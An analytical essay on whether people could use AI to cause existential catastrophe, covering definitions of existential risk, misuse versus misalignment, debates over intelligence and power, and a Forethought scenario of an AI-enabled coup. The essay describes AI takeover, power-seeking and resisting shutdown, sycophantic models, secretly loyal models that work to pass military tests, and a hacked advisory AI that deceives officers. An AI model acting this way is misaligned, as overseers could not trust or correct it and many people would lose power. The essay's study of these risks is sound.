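# Human Use of AI as an Existential Threat: Seizure of Power, Enslavement, War and Extinction

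## What the question asks

Existential risk from artificial intelligence is the possibility that AI contributes to human extinction or to damage that permanently ruins humanity's prospects. Much of the discussion concerns machines that escape human control. Another part concerns the people who control AI, which may do exactly what they ask. These people could include a ruler who no longer needs soldiers, a company that owns the only system of its kind, a government that fears losing a war, or a terrorist who gets expert help from AI.

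Whether people could use AI to cause an existential catastrophe, and how intelligent the AI would have to be, depends a good deal on how the terms are defined. "Existential" in particular has a stricter meaning here than in everyday use.

### What counts as an existential catastrophe

The standard definition of an existential risk comes from Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002): a risk where the bad outcome "would either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) calls the event itself an existential catastrophe. According to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, the book defines this as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. An existential catastrophe is either human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of what humanity could have become, such as a worldwide tyranny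 that never ends.

Ord groups global tyranny with human extinction because both are cases of lock-in, a situation that nobody can reverse. The locked-in future might contain no people, people but no civilization, or an intact civilization with "little or no value". In an interview with Andy Fitch for the *Los Angeles Review of Books*, he described this last possibility as "a world in chains", where a totalitarian regime has gained global power and enslaved people into extremely constrained lives. Billions of people might still be born in such a world, but neither they nor anyone after them could escape it. Ord granted that this may still sound technologically impossible, but thought that not much would need to change from present trends.

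Hilary Greaves makes a compatible point about extinction in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*. Humanity will eventually die out whatever it does, if only because of the heat death of the universe, so the catastrophe is extinction that comes too early, not extinction as such. If that is right, the loss is the future that never happens, and a regime that prevents most of that future causes much of the same loss even if it doesn't kill everyone.

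A rough calculation shows why it matters whether a tyranny is permanent. Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, supposes that the Earth stays habitable for another billion years and can support a billion people at a time. That makes 10⁹ × 10⁹ = 10¹⁸ years of human life, or about 10¹⁶ lives of a hundred years each. A global tyranny that lasts ten years would take up one hundred-millionth of that billion-year period, while a permanent one would take up nearly all of it. The calculation treats a life in the distant future as worth the same as a life now, which many people reject. Bostrom points out that one can reach a similar conclusion without that assumption, for instance from the philosopher Robert Adams's view that people owe some loyalty to the future of humanity as a shared project.

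Most of the horrors of history do not meet this standard. Bostrom's 2002 paper sorts harms by how many people they affect and whether the victims can recover. It classes a conventional world war, or a Nazi-style empire that lasted a decade, as "global" but "endurable", because humanity could eventually recover. Bostrom adds that "endurable" does not mean acceptable. He thought a nuclear exchange between India and Pakistan would also leave humanity's potential intact, although it might permanently destroy the cities it hit. However, he lists permanent enslavement beside genocide as a terminal harm for the people who suffer it, so permanently enslaving one nation would be as severe as an existential catastrophe but smaller in scope.

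Derek Parfit, whom Bostrom quotes in the 2013 paper, gave the best-known illustration. He compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's people, and one that kills 100%. Most people see the greater difference between peace and the first war, but Parfit saw it between the two wars, because only the death of everyone ends all the history that might have followed.

A national dictatorship is usually not an existential catastrophe, because it covers only one country and tends not to last. In *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, Imogen Stead and Hobbs describe the forces that have ended such regimes: generals and officials who could stage a coup, economic or military pressure from rival countries, the leader's death, and slow changes in a society's values. A dictatorship could be an existential catastrophe only if something disabled all of these forces everywhere. Grey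 and Segerie (2025) make a similar distinction in *The AI Risk Spectrum*. They call a risk catastrophic when the harm reaches roughly 10% of the world's population but recovery remains possible. They classify AI-enabled authoritarian control over hundreds of millions of people as catastrophic, and a stable totalitarian regime that nobody can remove as existential.

Wars and dictatorships still matter because one catastrophe can make another more likely. Ord told Fitch that ruling out war between great powers over the coming century would remove perhaps a tenth of the total existential risk. That figure is a guess, but it fits how most of these arguments treat war, as a cause or accelerant of existential catastrophe and rarely as the final outcome.

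Permanence is also the claim that sceptics have most reason to question. Bostrom observes that the longer the period considered, the less likely a civilization is to stay at one level of development, and the more likely it is to advance or decline. Anyone who claims that a regime would last forever therefore needs to explain why it would not end, as all past regimes have.

### Who directs the harm, and how capable the AI is

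Who directs the harm from a dangerous AI is a separate question from how capable the system is, though people often conflate the two. The robot armies of films give the orders and are also cleverer than everyone else, but a system can have either trait without the other.

Harms from AI differ in who, if anyone, directs them. Misuse is harm done by AI that does what the people directing it want. Misalignment is a mismatch between what an AI system pursues and what its developers or users intended. It ranges from a program that finds a loophole in its scoring rule to Bostrom's example of a machine that, asked to solve a mathematical problem, turns the solar system into a giant calculator and kills the person who asked. The most feared outcome of misalignment is an AI takeover, in which AI systems gain lasting control over humanity for their own ends. Sometimes no one directs the harm. Many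 firms and governments may each adopt AI for sensible reasons, and their combined choices may leave most people without work or influence. Grey and Segerie call such risks systemic, and warn that real cases will often mix the categories.

Ord similarly divides dystopias by how many of the people living under them want them, according to an entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement. A dystopia is undesired if none of them want it, enforced if some do, and desired if most or all do. Human misuse of AI fits the enforced kind most naturally, because somebody benefits from such a dystopia and has a reason to maintain it.

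A separate scale ranks AI by capability. Programs that recognise faces or sort messages are at the bottom. A common marker further up is AI that outperforms at least 90% of skilled adults across a wide range of non-physical tasks. Superintelligence, at the top, is AI that far exceeds the best humans at almost every intellectual task.

Enslavement, annihilation and misuse by an elite differ in who is in control and how capable the AI must be. One example of enslavement is the world government that Bostrom imagined in 2002, which uses advanced surveillance to protect itself from revolt. People direct it, and the AI has to watch, recognise and report. That seems to require much less than superintelligence, though watching may not be enough to prevent a revolt.

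Bostrom's "doomsday virus" is an example of annihilation. It spreads unnoticed for a long time and then kills most of those it infects. A person again directs the harm, because a tyrant, terrorist or lunatic releases the virus on purpose. Bostrom's example does not involve AI, but Grey and Segerie describe a role it could play. With AI assistance, a single motivated person might do what used to take teams of experts and a great deal of money. That AI would fall somewhere in the middle of the scale, since it would need to be good at biology but would not need to outwit humanity.

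An elite could misuse even an AI as capable as those in AI takeover scenarios, while remaining in charge of it. In Bostrom's example, a small group controls the first superintelligence and chooses its goals, so the world afterwards reflects whatever those few people happened to value.

This last case matters for safety research. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) dispute a common view among those who expect superintelligence, that everything depends on alignment, the task of getting AI to pursue what people intend, because aligned AI can solve the remaining problems. They list "human takeover, by whoever controls superintelligence" as a challenge alongside AI takeover. Their position seems hard to escape, because even if engineers solved alignment completely, the system would pursue what its controllers want, and everyone else's prospects would depend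 on who the controllers were and what still held them in check.

### An old worry

Fear of what people might do with thinking machines is older than the name "artificial intelligence". Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. In 1947, while writing his technical book on the subject, he saw "a very slight hope" that the understanding the field offered might outweigh its contribution to the concentration of power.

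Wiener (1950) followed with a popular sequel, *The Human Use of Human Beings*. In the first edition, he said he wanted to show what machines could do in work that everyone had assumed only people could do, and to warn against "a purely selfish exploitation of these possibilities". He disliked organizations in which all orders come from above and nothing returns from below, and he called the book a protest against this inhuman use of human beings.

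Wiener states the danger most exactly in a late chapter of the revised edition, published in 1954, where he starts from chess. Claude Shannon of Bell Telephone Laboratories had suggested that a chess-playing machine might be a first step towards one that evaluates military situations and picks the best move. Père Dubarle, a Dominican friar, went further in his December 1948 review of Wiener's technical book in *Le Monde*, imagining a *machine à gouverner*, or governing machine. It would gather information on things like production and the market, combine it with the average psychology of human beings, and calculate what would most probably happen next. The state that owned it would be the best-informed player in every game, and could offer everyone else a choice between immediate ruin and planned cooperation, without any outside violence.

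Dubarle did not expect the machine soon, because the rules of human affairs keep changing while one tries to predict them. He thought the predictions would hold steady only if the mass of people stayed ignorant enough for a skilled player to exploit, or if people had enough goodwill to hand their decisions to one or a few players with arbitrary privileges.

Wiener replied that the machine was far too crude to be feared as a ruler itself. He worried that "a human being or a block of human beings" might use such machines, which could do nothing on their own, to tighten their hold on everyone else. He added that political leaders might also control their populations without machines, through techniques as narrow and indifferent to human possibility as if someone had conceived them mechanically.

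Wiener can be cited on both sides, though. He was calm about machine rule because the machines he knew could not take account of the wide range of chance in human life, but he qualified that limit with "yet" and "so far". His 1960 article *Some moral and technical consequences of automation* argued that machines can and do transcend some of their designers' limitations, and that this may make them dangerous as well as effective.

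### Two views and six questions

Opinion today is divided between two views that both appear in Wiener's writing. On one view, the danger comes from the intelligence gap. Humans control the fate of chimpanzees because of humans' mental abilities, as Ord put it to Fitch, and AI that surpassed humans could come to control the fate of humans. It would then matter much less who built the system, and for what purpose, than whether anyone could still control it.

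On the other view, the danger comes from how people use AI. One actor or a small group could use it to disempower most people in a way that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse, to use Stead and Hobbs's definition. This could happen even if the AI had no goals of its own, as long as it served that actor or group.

Neither view settles a particular case. A story about a coup, a war or a plague, whether it has happened or somebody has imagined it, has to answer six questions before it amounts to a path to existential catastrophe:

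1. Who acts? It may be a head of state, a company, an army, a lone attacker, the AI systems themselves, or nobody in particular.
2. Why would they do it? Plenty of people have wanted power over others. Far fewer have wanted everyone dead, themselves included.
3. What does AI add? Tyrants and weapons existed before it, so the story has to name something they lacked.
4. Which obstacles must fail? Courts, soldiers who refuse an order, rival states and plain physical difficulty have all stopped people before.
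5. What makes the result worldwide and permanent? A disaster that ends at a border, or with a funeral, is a disaster of another kind.
6. How capable must the AI be? The answer may be a system that people already use, or superintelligence, or something in between.

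## Whether intelligence or human use is the source of danger

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, makes the bluntest case that the danger comes from the gap in intelligence between humans and a superintelligence. They think nobody could steer a superintelligence built with anything like today's methods, so the builder's intentions hardly matter. If they are right, it is mostly pointless to worry about who might misuse one.

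### From a smarter machine to extinction

The argument has four premises:

1. AI can become far more capable than people at nearly everything that matters for getting things done, including science, engineering and strategy.
2. Developers who use present methods will fail to give it the goals they intend.
3. Whatever goals it ends up with, power and resources will help it reach them, and people will be in the way.
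4. An AI that capable would win.

In this argument, people die because they might interfere with the AI or because they live on resources it can use for something else, so the conclusion doesn't depend on anyone hating humanity.

El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, attacks the first premise hardest. He traces it to the mathematician I. J. Good, who suggested in 1965 that a machine better than people at designing machines would design a better one still, and so on in an "intelligence explosion". El Louadi finds no instance of this up to November 2025. By his account, experiments in self-improvement produced modest gains that levelled off after a cycle or two, and human researchers came up with every major new design.

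El Louadi's claim that no acceleration has happened yet could become outdated, and he grants that his data do not rule out a later one. His two charts are also weaker evidence than he takes them to be. One shows the error of AI models falling smoothly since 2012, but he predicted those errors from the growth in computing power instead of measuring them. His formula assumes smooth improvement, so the chart could hardly have shown a sudden break. The other chart compares research spending, which rose from $52 billion to a projected $250 billion a year, with yearly gains on a multiple-choice exam called MMLU, which fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025. Gains on any exam shrink as scores approach 100%, whatever is happening to the underlying ability.

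None of the four premises requires an intelligence explosion. They would also apply to an AI that took thirty years to overtake people. The speed affects how much warning people get and how many mistakes they can correct along the way.

According to *Why They Disagree* (Truong, Puranam and Koçak, 2025), the computer scientists Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy disagree about the second premise. LeCun thinks designers can control how AI behaves, and expects safety to improve through decades of small steps, as it did with jet engines. Yampolskiy thinks that controlling superintelligence is impossible and that a single failure could leave no chance to try again.

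El Louadi agrees with LeCun, and points out that today's models tend to give users the answers they want to hear, which looks more like excessive deference than pursuit of power. I think this evidence supports the opposing view at least as well. Developers wanted accurate answers, but their training methods produced flattering ones, which is a small case of the mismatch that the second premise describes. It doesn't show that the mismatch would ever become lethal.

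The third premise is instrumental convergence, the idea that very different final goals call for the same intermediate steps, such as gathering resources and avoiding shutdown. The philosophers Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung defend it against two objections in *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025). The first comes from the philosopher Nathaniel Sharadin, who argues that usefulness is comparative. Extreme power might help with a goal but help no more than moderate power would, or less than working on the goal directly, especially given the drawbacks of fighting humanity.

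Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung give three replies. First, more power can always further a goal that has no limit in time or space, such as maximising pleasure, but not a limited goal such as having fun tonight. Second, a fast enough system could work on its goal directly and gather power at the same time. Third, an AI sufficiently superior to people could disempower them with little effort.

The other objection is that advanced AI may not pursue any single goal, but may instead have many habits, learned in training, that different situations trigger. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung answer that such a system would probably still learn to plan because planning is so useful, and that training could also select for power-seeking habits because they are useful. They add that many humans would plausibly take control of humanity if they could do so securely, although humans are hardly single-minded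 maximisers. They use this comparison to support a claim about AI, but it applies equally to the people who own AI systems.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung call the argument credible but say that establishing it would take extensive empirical evidence. Their reply about the downsides of seizing power also relies on the fourth premise. Those downsides are small only for an AI that would win easily, so much of the argument depends on whether greater intelligence brings the ability to win.

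### Whether intelligence brings power

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor deny that intelligence leads to power. They define power as the ability to change one's environment, and they think humans owe theirs far more to tools and institutions than to their brains. They expect AI to spread roughly as electricity did, over decades, while firms and governments reorganise around it and decide what to entrust to it. The 2025 article *AGI: the illusion that distorts and distracts digital governance* also rejects the claim that intelligence leads to power.

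Ordinary experience gives this view some support, since the most intelligent person in a country seldom runs it. Some of the speakers whom Truong and colleagues studied add that advanced AI could not suddenly spread around the world, because it needs specialised data centres that take years to build. They also argue that an AI that couldn't maintain its own hardware would depend on human civilization. If it destroyed that civilization, it would stop working, perhaps leaving some people alive.

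The usual reply is that an AI differs from a clever person in more than intelligence. In the talk *ASI existential risk*, the scientist Michael Nielsen (2025) argues that whoever can build one such mind can run a million of them, each a thousand times faster. Taken literally, these figures amount to a billion years of thinking every year.

Thinking is only part of most projects, though. Suppose a weapons programme takes ten years, nine of them spent on thinking and one on waiting for experiments to run. An AI that thinks a thousand times faster cuts the nine years to about three days, but the programme still takes just over a year. If a fraction *s* of the work can't be sped up and the rest goes *k* times faster, the whole project goes 1/(*s* + (1 − *s*)/*k*) times faster, which can never exceed 1/*s*, or ten in this example. A million copies could run more experiments side by side, but only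 if they had a great many laboratories. So speed and numbers bring a lot of power in fields limited mainly by thinking, such as software, and less in fields limited by physical work.

An AI may not need to seize access to machines. Nielsen notes that people already entrust lethal decisions to guided missiles and financial decisions to trading algorithms. Those algorithms contributed to the "Flash Crash" of 2010, when markets lost more than a trillion dollars in 36 minutes. The Soviet Union built a system called Dead Hand to launch a nuclear counterstrike automatically if its leaders were killed. A dangerous system might also be hard to switch off. Nielsen asks whether anyone could switch off Facebook or X if they turned out to be bad for society, since too many people depend on them and powerful interests defend them.

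These examples counter the claim that people would never hand over that much power. They don't show that intelligence produces power by itself, and in a way they support the sceptics' point, because in each case humans decided to connect the machine to the missiles or the market.

The objection is also much weaker against the risk of misuse than against the risk of AI takeover. An AI acting alone would have to obtain money, weapons and legal authority, which a president or a large company already has. Such an operator may not have enough skilled and obedient people, but AI could supply that labour without having any power of its own.

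### Power, whoever holds it

Nielsen thinks much of this dispute is beside the point because the danger lies in the power that superintelligence confers, and it makes little difference whether people or runaway machines wield it. He complains that listeners think he is either denying that AI could escape control or worrying only about misuse, when he means neither.

His argument starts from a "recipe for ruin", a technology that is cheap and easy to make and could end humanity, or kill more than 90% of it. Bostrom called this possibility the vulnerable world hypothesis. Bostrom's 2019 paper of that name compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. So far humanity has drawn only balls that were harmless, or harmful in ways it could survive, but the urn may also hold a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilization that discovers it. The default is the world's present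 condition, in which governments can't reliably stop every individual and nobody can reliably stop governments. The hypothesis is that at some level of technology, devastation becomes extremely likely unless the world leaves that condition.

No one knows whether the urn holds such a ball, and Nielsen admits that nobody has found a recipe for ruin yet. One of his candidates is mirror bacteria, hypothetical organisms whose molecules are all mirror images of the natural ones. Some scientists think that immune systems would fail to recognise them, and several who had worked towards making such organisms publicly gave up the work. Another candidate is an easily made nuclear bomb. Ted Taylor, a leading American weapons designer, told the writer John McPhee that he knew a way to make one that was so simple he didn't want to describe it. The fissile material is still hard to get, though. Homemade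 bombs would not end humanity by themselves, but they might set off a war between nuclear powers.

Nielsen agrees that this argument is about scientific ingenuity and has little to do with superintelligence, as a sceptic might say. But he claims superintelligence would speed up the search, so people might find within years what they would otherwise have taken centuries to find, or never found. It would also reduce the expertise a user needs. He makes the same point against proposals to keep up with AI by enhancing human brains, since enhanced humans could find the recipe too.

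Somebody would then have to use the dangerous capability. Nielsen points to a long history of groups that wanted to bring about the apocalypse, including the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, though most were not very competent. He responds to the objection that governments could monitor the few people who want to destroy the world by arguing that many more people want to dominate others and would compete for dangerous capabilities. This seems true, but it is a different threat. People who want to rule need others left alive to rule, so a desire for power leads to extinction only through a further step, such as an arms race that ends in a war nobody intended.

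The last defence is whatever might stop the user. Developers can train an AI to refuse harmful requests, but Nielsen thinks these guardrails are unstable because armies, open-source programmers and consumer companies will disagree about what counts as "safe", whereas "understand reality" gives developers a clear target. Guardrails are also cheap to remove. The biologist Kevin Esvelt found that a few hundred dollars of further training made an openly available model far more helpful with pandemic agents.

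Societies can take precautions outside the AI itself, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA, using the police and intelligence agencies, and running defensive AI. Nielsen calls this the best sceptical reply, because dealing with problems as they arise has worked for thousands of inventions. He doubts that institutions will keep up this time, and recalls that Admiral William Leahy, who had taught physics and chemistry at the US Naval Academy, assured President Truman that the atomic bomb would never go off. That example shows that experts can be wrong, but not in which direction they are wrong now. Nielsen also mentions the best counterexample to his doubt, which is that people in 5000 BCE would surely have expected disaster from a world in which everyone had a thousand times as much destructive power, but laws and institutions improved instead.

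If any individual can end civilization, somebody has to watch every individual, and Bostrom's "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" considers surveillance on that scale. This remedy creates another danger, because whoever ran the surveillance would have much of the equipment for a permanent tyranny.

### Whether talk of extinction distracts

El Louadi agrees with Nielsen that power is the problem but draws nearly the opposite lesson. He thinks the power of a few companies is already dangerous, and that talk of extinction helps to hide this. He relies on two critics of the technology industry. Shoshana Zuboff coined the term "surveillance capitalism" for an economy that extracts data about people's behaviour and profits from it. Meredith Whittaker, president of the messaging service Signal, said in November 2025 that computing and economic power was concentrated to a historic degree in three or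 four companies, while public conversation drifted towards science fiction.

El Louadi sorts the risks into two levels. The observable ones include job losses, biased systems and the concentration of power, for which he cites an estimate that four firms control 90% of computing power. The speculative ones are misaligned superintelligence and self-improving AI. He says confusing the two has three consequences. First, policy attention and money go to threats that may never appear. Second, the biggest companies present themselves as the only ones competent to keep AI safe, and so escape antitrust and privacy rules. Third, the public accepts present harms as necessary to avoid a future apocalypse.

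The second of these harms seems the most plausible to me, since a company has an obvious interest in rules that only it can meet. But El Louadi calls all three observable without measuring any of them. To show that distraction happens, we would need evidence that people who hear about extinction care less about monopolies or surveillance than they otherwise would, or that legislators drop those issues when they take up extinction. We also can't learn much about whether an idea is true from someone's motive for spreading it, since companies might exaggerate the power of AI to attract investors and still be building something dangerous.

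A more direct reply is that concentrated power may itself be an existential risk. If a few companies or governments controlled AI that could replace soldiers, officials and workers, the harm could go beyond overcharging customers to the extreme power concentration that Stead and Hobbs describe. El Louadi gives some reason to take this seriously, because he rates the concentration of power as hard to deal with in his table and says that most of the other observable risks are easier to manage.

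However, this reply means that the concentration of power also belongs partly among the risks he calls speculative. We can observe the present market share of a few firms, but nobody has seen AI produce a regime that outlasts every rival, revolt and succession. People who find corporate power a more solid worry than extinction are right about today's evidence, but the claim that such power could become permanent needs its own argument, just as the claim of an AI takeover does.

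### How obedient AI could add to the danger

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that if human power and machine power can both be catastrophic, reducing one risk may increase the other. A misaligned AI that is powerful enough to dominate humanity may take over. An aligned AI with the same power would let its operators dominate humanity, perhaps covertly or by manipulating whole populations into accepting them as leaders. If several people had access to it, any of them could try to seize power this way.

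Large-scale misuse also seems to require alignment. A would-be dictator can't base a regime on AI that ignores orders or follows its own plans. Alignment failures are therefore also obstacles to tyranny, though nobody should want to rely on them.

A toy calculation shows what the tradeoff implies. Let *a* be the chance that operators control a very powerful AI, *t* the chance of catastrophe if they don't, and *m* the chance of catastrophe if they do. The total risk is

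(1 − *a*)*t* + *am* = *t* − *a*(*t* − *m*).

More control lowers the total whenever *t* is greater than *m*. With the invented values *t* = 0.5 and *m* = 0.2, raising *a* from 0.5 to 0.9 cuts the total from 0.35 to 0.23. But the part from misuse rises from 0.10 to 0.18, which is most of the new total. Yudkowsky and Soares put *t* close to 1, so for them control would be worth almost any increase in misuse. Someone who thinks that AI will have no tendency to seize power but that its owners will would expect more control to raise the total.

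The formula leaves out Nielsen's main complaint, that work on alignment also changes how soon powerful AI arrives. He cites reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgments of its answers. Safety researchers developed the method, and it made ChatGPT polite enough to become one of the fastest-spreading consumer products in history. That success helped set off a race to superintelligence. He also doubts that one well-behaved system would solve the problem, because unless its owner "rises to totalitarian dominance", others will build their own systems for conflicting purposes.

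How much alignment a misuser needs depends on the goal. A terrorist who wants help with a pathogen needs accurate answers on one subject for a few months. A ruler who replaces an army with AI needs it to obey for decades, including in untested situations, and to refuse commands from anyone else. So the tradeoff is probably weaker for one-off destruction, where a fairly unreliable system may already be enough, and stronger for seizing and keeping power.

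Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung describe the tradeoff as dependent on context. They think some approaches to alignment could in principle reduce takeover risk without adding to misuse, and that with luck humanity could avoid both kinds of catastrophe. But they judge that many current techniques, and foreseeable improvements, plausibly make catastrophic misuse easier. They consider good governance especially important, and also recommend robustness, so that users can't easily trick or retrain a system out of its refusals, and AI control methods, which limit the harm an AI can do even if its goals are wrong.

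An AI that follows its operators in most things but reliably refuses to help anyone seize power or build a weapon of mass destruction would be less useful to a tyrant than a perfectly obedient one, and it need not be any more likely to take over. But whoever chooses what it refuses can presumably change that choice later. The refusals may hold against customers and people who steal the AI, but a company or government that trains its own AI can train one without them. Protection against those developers has to come from outside the AI, through laws, inspections and employees who would notice the change.

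### What guests on one podcast disagree about

Truong and colleagues tried to find out where such disagreements begin by analysing Lex Fridman's podcast, whose guests include many of the best-known speakers on AI. They collected transcripts of 463 episodes up to April 2025 and used language models to do most of the reading. DeepSeek-V3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet worked separately, and GPT-4.1 compared and combined their results. The models identified each speaker's conclusions about AI and broke the reasoning behind each conclusion into a chain of premises, including unstated ones. They labelled each premise as a fact, a forecast, a definition, a causal claim or a moral judgment.

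The models then paired optimistic conclusions about extinction with pessimistic ones and looked for the earliest premise on which the speakers disagreed. In the first version of the study, 1,072 of 1,118 pairs contained a real disagreement. Of these disagreements, 37% began with a claim about causes and only about 1% with a moral judgment. In a larger revision from September 2026, which covers 7,477 pairs, 40% began with causes, 26% with forecasts, 19% with facts and 11% with value judgments. Value judgments here include disputes over what counts as good evidence, such as whether anyone can assign a probability to AI doom. Few guests seem to disagree about whether extinction would be bad.

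The revision also groups the chains by the mechanism they describe. Under the question of whether the risk is human misuse or autonomous AI, it counts 12 chains on the optimistic side and 16 on the pessimistic side:

| Mechanism | Side | Chains |
|---|---|---|
| The risk is human misuse, not autonomous AI | Optimistic | 8 |
| The real risk is that AI amplifies social and economic harms | Optimistic | 4 |
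| Concentrated AI power enables authoritarian control | Pessimistic | 7 |
| AI empowers malevolent people to cause catastrophe | Pessimistic | 3 |
| Powerful AI requires informed governance | Pessimistic | 2 |
| Militarised robots help build the means of humanity's destruction | Pessimistic | 1 |
| AI weakens independent thought and resistance to oppression | Pessimistic | 1 |
| Early open release puts uncontrolled AI into the world | Pessimistic | 1 |
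| The move to digital life makes AI more destructive | Pessimistic | 1 |

The label "optimistic" is a little misleading here. The eight speakers represented in the first row agree that AI can do serious damage through manipulation, surveillance and weapons. They are optimistic only because they think AI is a tool and can't act on its own. The seven represented in the third row start from much the same view of what people can do with AI and conclude that control over whole populations could become permanent. Both groups could be right, since a tool with no will of its own could still keep a dictator in power. Their views conflict only when someone treats human misuse as a reason to dismiss every other danger.

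Truong and colleagues say that evidence can do little to settle where the risk fundamentally comes from. That may be too pessimistic, because parts of the question can be tested. Esvelt's experiment measured how cheaply a user can remove a safeguard, and similar work could measure how reliably an AI obeys over long tasks. Misaligned superintelligence is still the most frequent pessimistic mechanism under any question, with 14 chains from 12 speakers, twice as many chains as authoritarian control. These figures come from one podcast, whose host chose both the guests and the questions, and about 88% of the guests were men.

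## A scenario in which a small group seizes a state with AI

To rule a population with AI, someone first has to get control of a state. In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that a small group, or even one person, could take over an established democracy, because AI could do the work that plotters have always needed other people to do.

### Why coups have needed people

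Between 1950 and 2010, soldiers or other elites carried out more than 200 successful coups, and they needed many people to cooperate. Even a dictator depends on troops to fight, officials to carry out orders and workers to keep the economy going. Soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd, and officials can stall, resign or talk to a journalist. Forethought adds that coup attempts are rare in mature democracies, because soldiers there are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too.

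What soldiers expect of each other may matter as much as their own loyalty. The political scientist Naunihal Singh, in *Seizing Power*, drew on 300 hours of interviews with coup participants and on data about 471 attempts between 1950 and 2000. About half of coups fail. To explain which ones succeed, Singh treats a coup as a coordination game, in which each person's best choice depends on what the others will do. Sutton (2016), in a review also titled *Seizing Power*, contrasts this with the common view that coups happen when military leaders use force against their political masters. An officer who hears that a coup has begun can't easily tell whether it will succeed, and *#Reviewing Seizing Power*, in The Strategy Bridge, calls choosing the wrong side "supremely dangerous".

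A toy calculation shows how this works. Suppose an officer who joins a failed coup loses 10 units of whatever he cares about (his freedom, say), and an officer who resists a successful one loses 2 (his career). If he thinks the coup has a probability *p* of succeeding, he should join when 2*p* > 10(1 − *p*), or when *p* is above about 83%. His opinion of the government plays no part in this calculation. A rumour that raises every officer's estimate from 80% to 85% would lead the whole garrison to join, even if the plotters had gained no weapons. Plotters therefore have a strong reason to look as if they have already won.

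AI could help a small group seize a state without robot soldiers, by letting the group control what human soldiers believe about each other. In one of Forethought's scenarios, most of a military's officers rely on the same AI system for strategic advice. A few senior officials hack the system so that it tells all the officers at once that a coup has broad support and has effectively succeeded. The plotters then occupy the key buildings without serious opposition.

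AI could also replace the officers, so a group seizing power would not need to persuade them to cooperate. Torges (2026), in *Single points of failure in military AI command*, describes an army as a network in which each level breaks its orders down into smaller ones for the level below. People mostly obey, but they have a little freedom to question an order, carry it out slowly, or refuse it if it is plainly unlawful. Perfectly loyal machines would do none of these things. In the US Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft programme, one crewed aircraft directs a handful of drones that replace human wingmen. A lead drone could direct a swarm in the same way, and another system could direct several swarms, until the only human left in the chain of command was the one at the top.

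Torges thinks the danger grows long before that, because it depends on how few people or systems control a decisive share of the force. Dean Ball of OpenAI makes a similar point about the whole state in *These Parchment Barriers*, saying that power has always depended on the cooperation of many human beings.

### Loyal AI, secretly loyal AI and exclusive access

Forethought describes three risk factors that AI would bring if it surpassed the top human experts in fields like weapons development, strategic planning, persuasion and hacking.

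The first is AI that is openly loyal to one leader, which here means it puts that person's orders above everything else. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar don't expect this by default, since armies and governments would face pressure to make their AI follow the law. But they think it could happen without anyone planning a coup. Suppose a military buys robot soldiers during a crisis, and the head of state insists that they obey him as commander-in-chief. The developers train them to follow both the law and the head of state, but never settle which to obey when the two conflict. In some situations the robots will then carry out illegal orders.

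A better rule would also be hard to write. In a constitutional crisis, courts and presidents may disagree about what the law is, and somebody has to decide whose interpretation the robots should follow. People may not trust a machine to judge that, but a machine that always defers to its commander can't stop him from staging a coup.

The second risk factor is secret loyalty, in which an AI appears to serve an institution, such as an army, while advancing someone else's interests. Forethought considers executives of leading AI companies the most likely people to arrange this, although an official, a senior employee or a foreign government might also try.

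The third is exclusive access, where a few people have far more capable AI than anyone else. Forethought gives several reasons to expect fewer leading AI projects in future. It cites a forecast that the largest training run would cost over a billion dollars by the start of 2027, and points out that a government might merge the projects for security. Access may also narrow inside each project. Companies currently let many researchers use their best models because they need those researchers to build the next ones. If AI did that work, a chief executive could share the best model with only a few others, and outsiders might not know how good it was.

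These factors can reinforce one another. A president with a brilliant private AI adviser could ask it how to get loyal AI into the army, and a company boss could use openly loyal AI to build secretly loyal AI.

### How many workers a plotter could have

A person with exclusive access could command an enormous workforce. Forethought estimates that by 2030 one AI project could run 1 billion to 10 billion copies of an AI as capable as a human. Each copy could work 8,760 hours a year without a break, about five times as many as a full-time employee. Together, the copies could do the work of 5 to 50 billion people, compared with a total human workforce of under four billion.

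The main assumption is that the AI would need no more computing operations than a human brain to do the same work. If it needed a thousand times more, the same computers would run 1 to 10 million copies and do the work of 5 to 50 million people. That reduction would matter, but one company would still have more staff than any army has soldiers.

Forethought also expects each copy to think much faster than a person, perhaps doing a month's or even a year's thinking in a day. But the number of copies can't simply be multiplied by their speed, because a copy that runs thirty times as fast needs roughly thirty times the computing power, and the same computers can therefore run fewer of them.

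Such a workforce would be less useful for building a private army, which takes machines and factories as well as thinking. Forethought cites a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs $18 an hour to run and might cost less than $1 an hour once manufacturers make enough of them, but it says robots are still far from matching people at every physical task.

### From a company to a military seizure

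The path that runs from an AI company to a coup goes roughly as follows:

1. A leading AI company replaces its senior engineers with AI. Some of the engineers want the AI to refuse unethical instructions, but management says that would hurt productivity. It refuses only illegal ones.
2. The chief executive tells the AI engineers to make the next generation of models secretly loyal to him. This is unethical but may not be illegal, and there are hardly any human engineers left to notice.
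3. Each generation of models helps to build the next one and passes the loyalty on.
4. The company pulls ahead of its rivals, and the military starts using its AI to design and run weapons. The military tests the systems carefully, but they put a lot of effort into passing, and the testers have weaker AI of their own.
5. Fear of a foreign rival pushes the military to deploy the systems quickly. They don't have to make up the whole force. Historically, a few battalions have been enough when they could keep the others from intervening.
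6. The executive gives the order.

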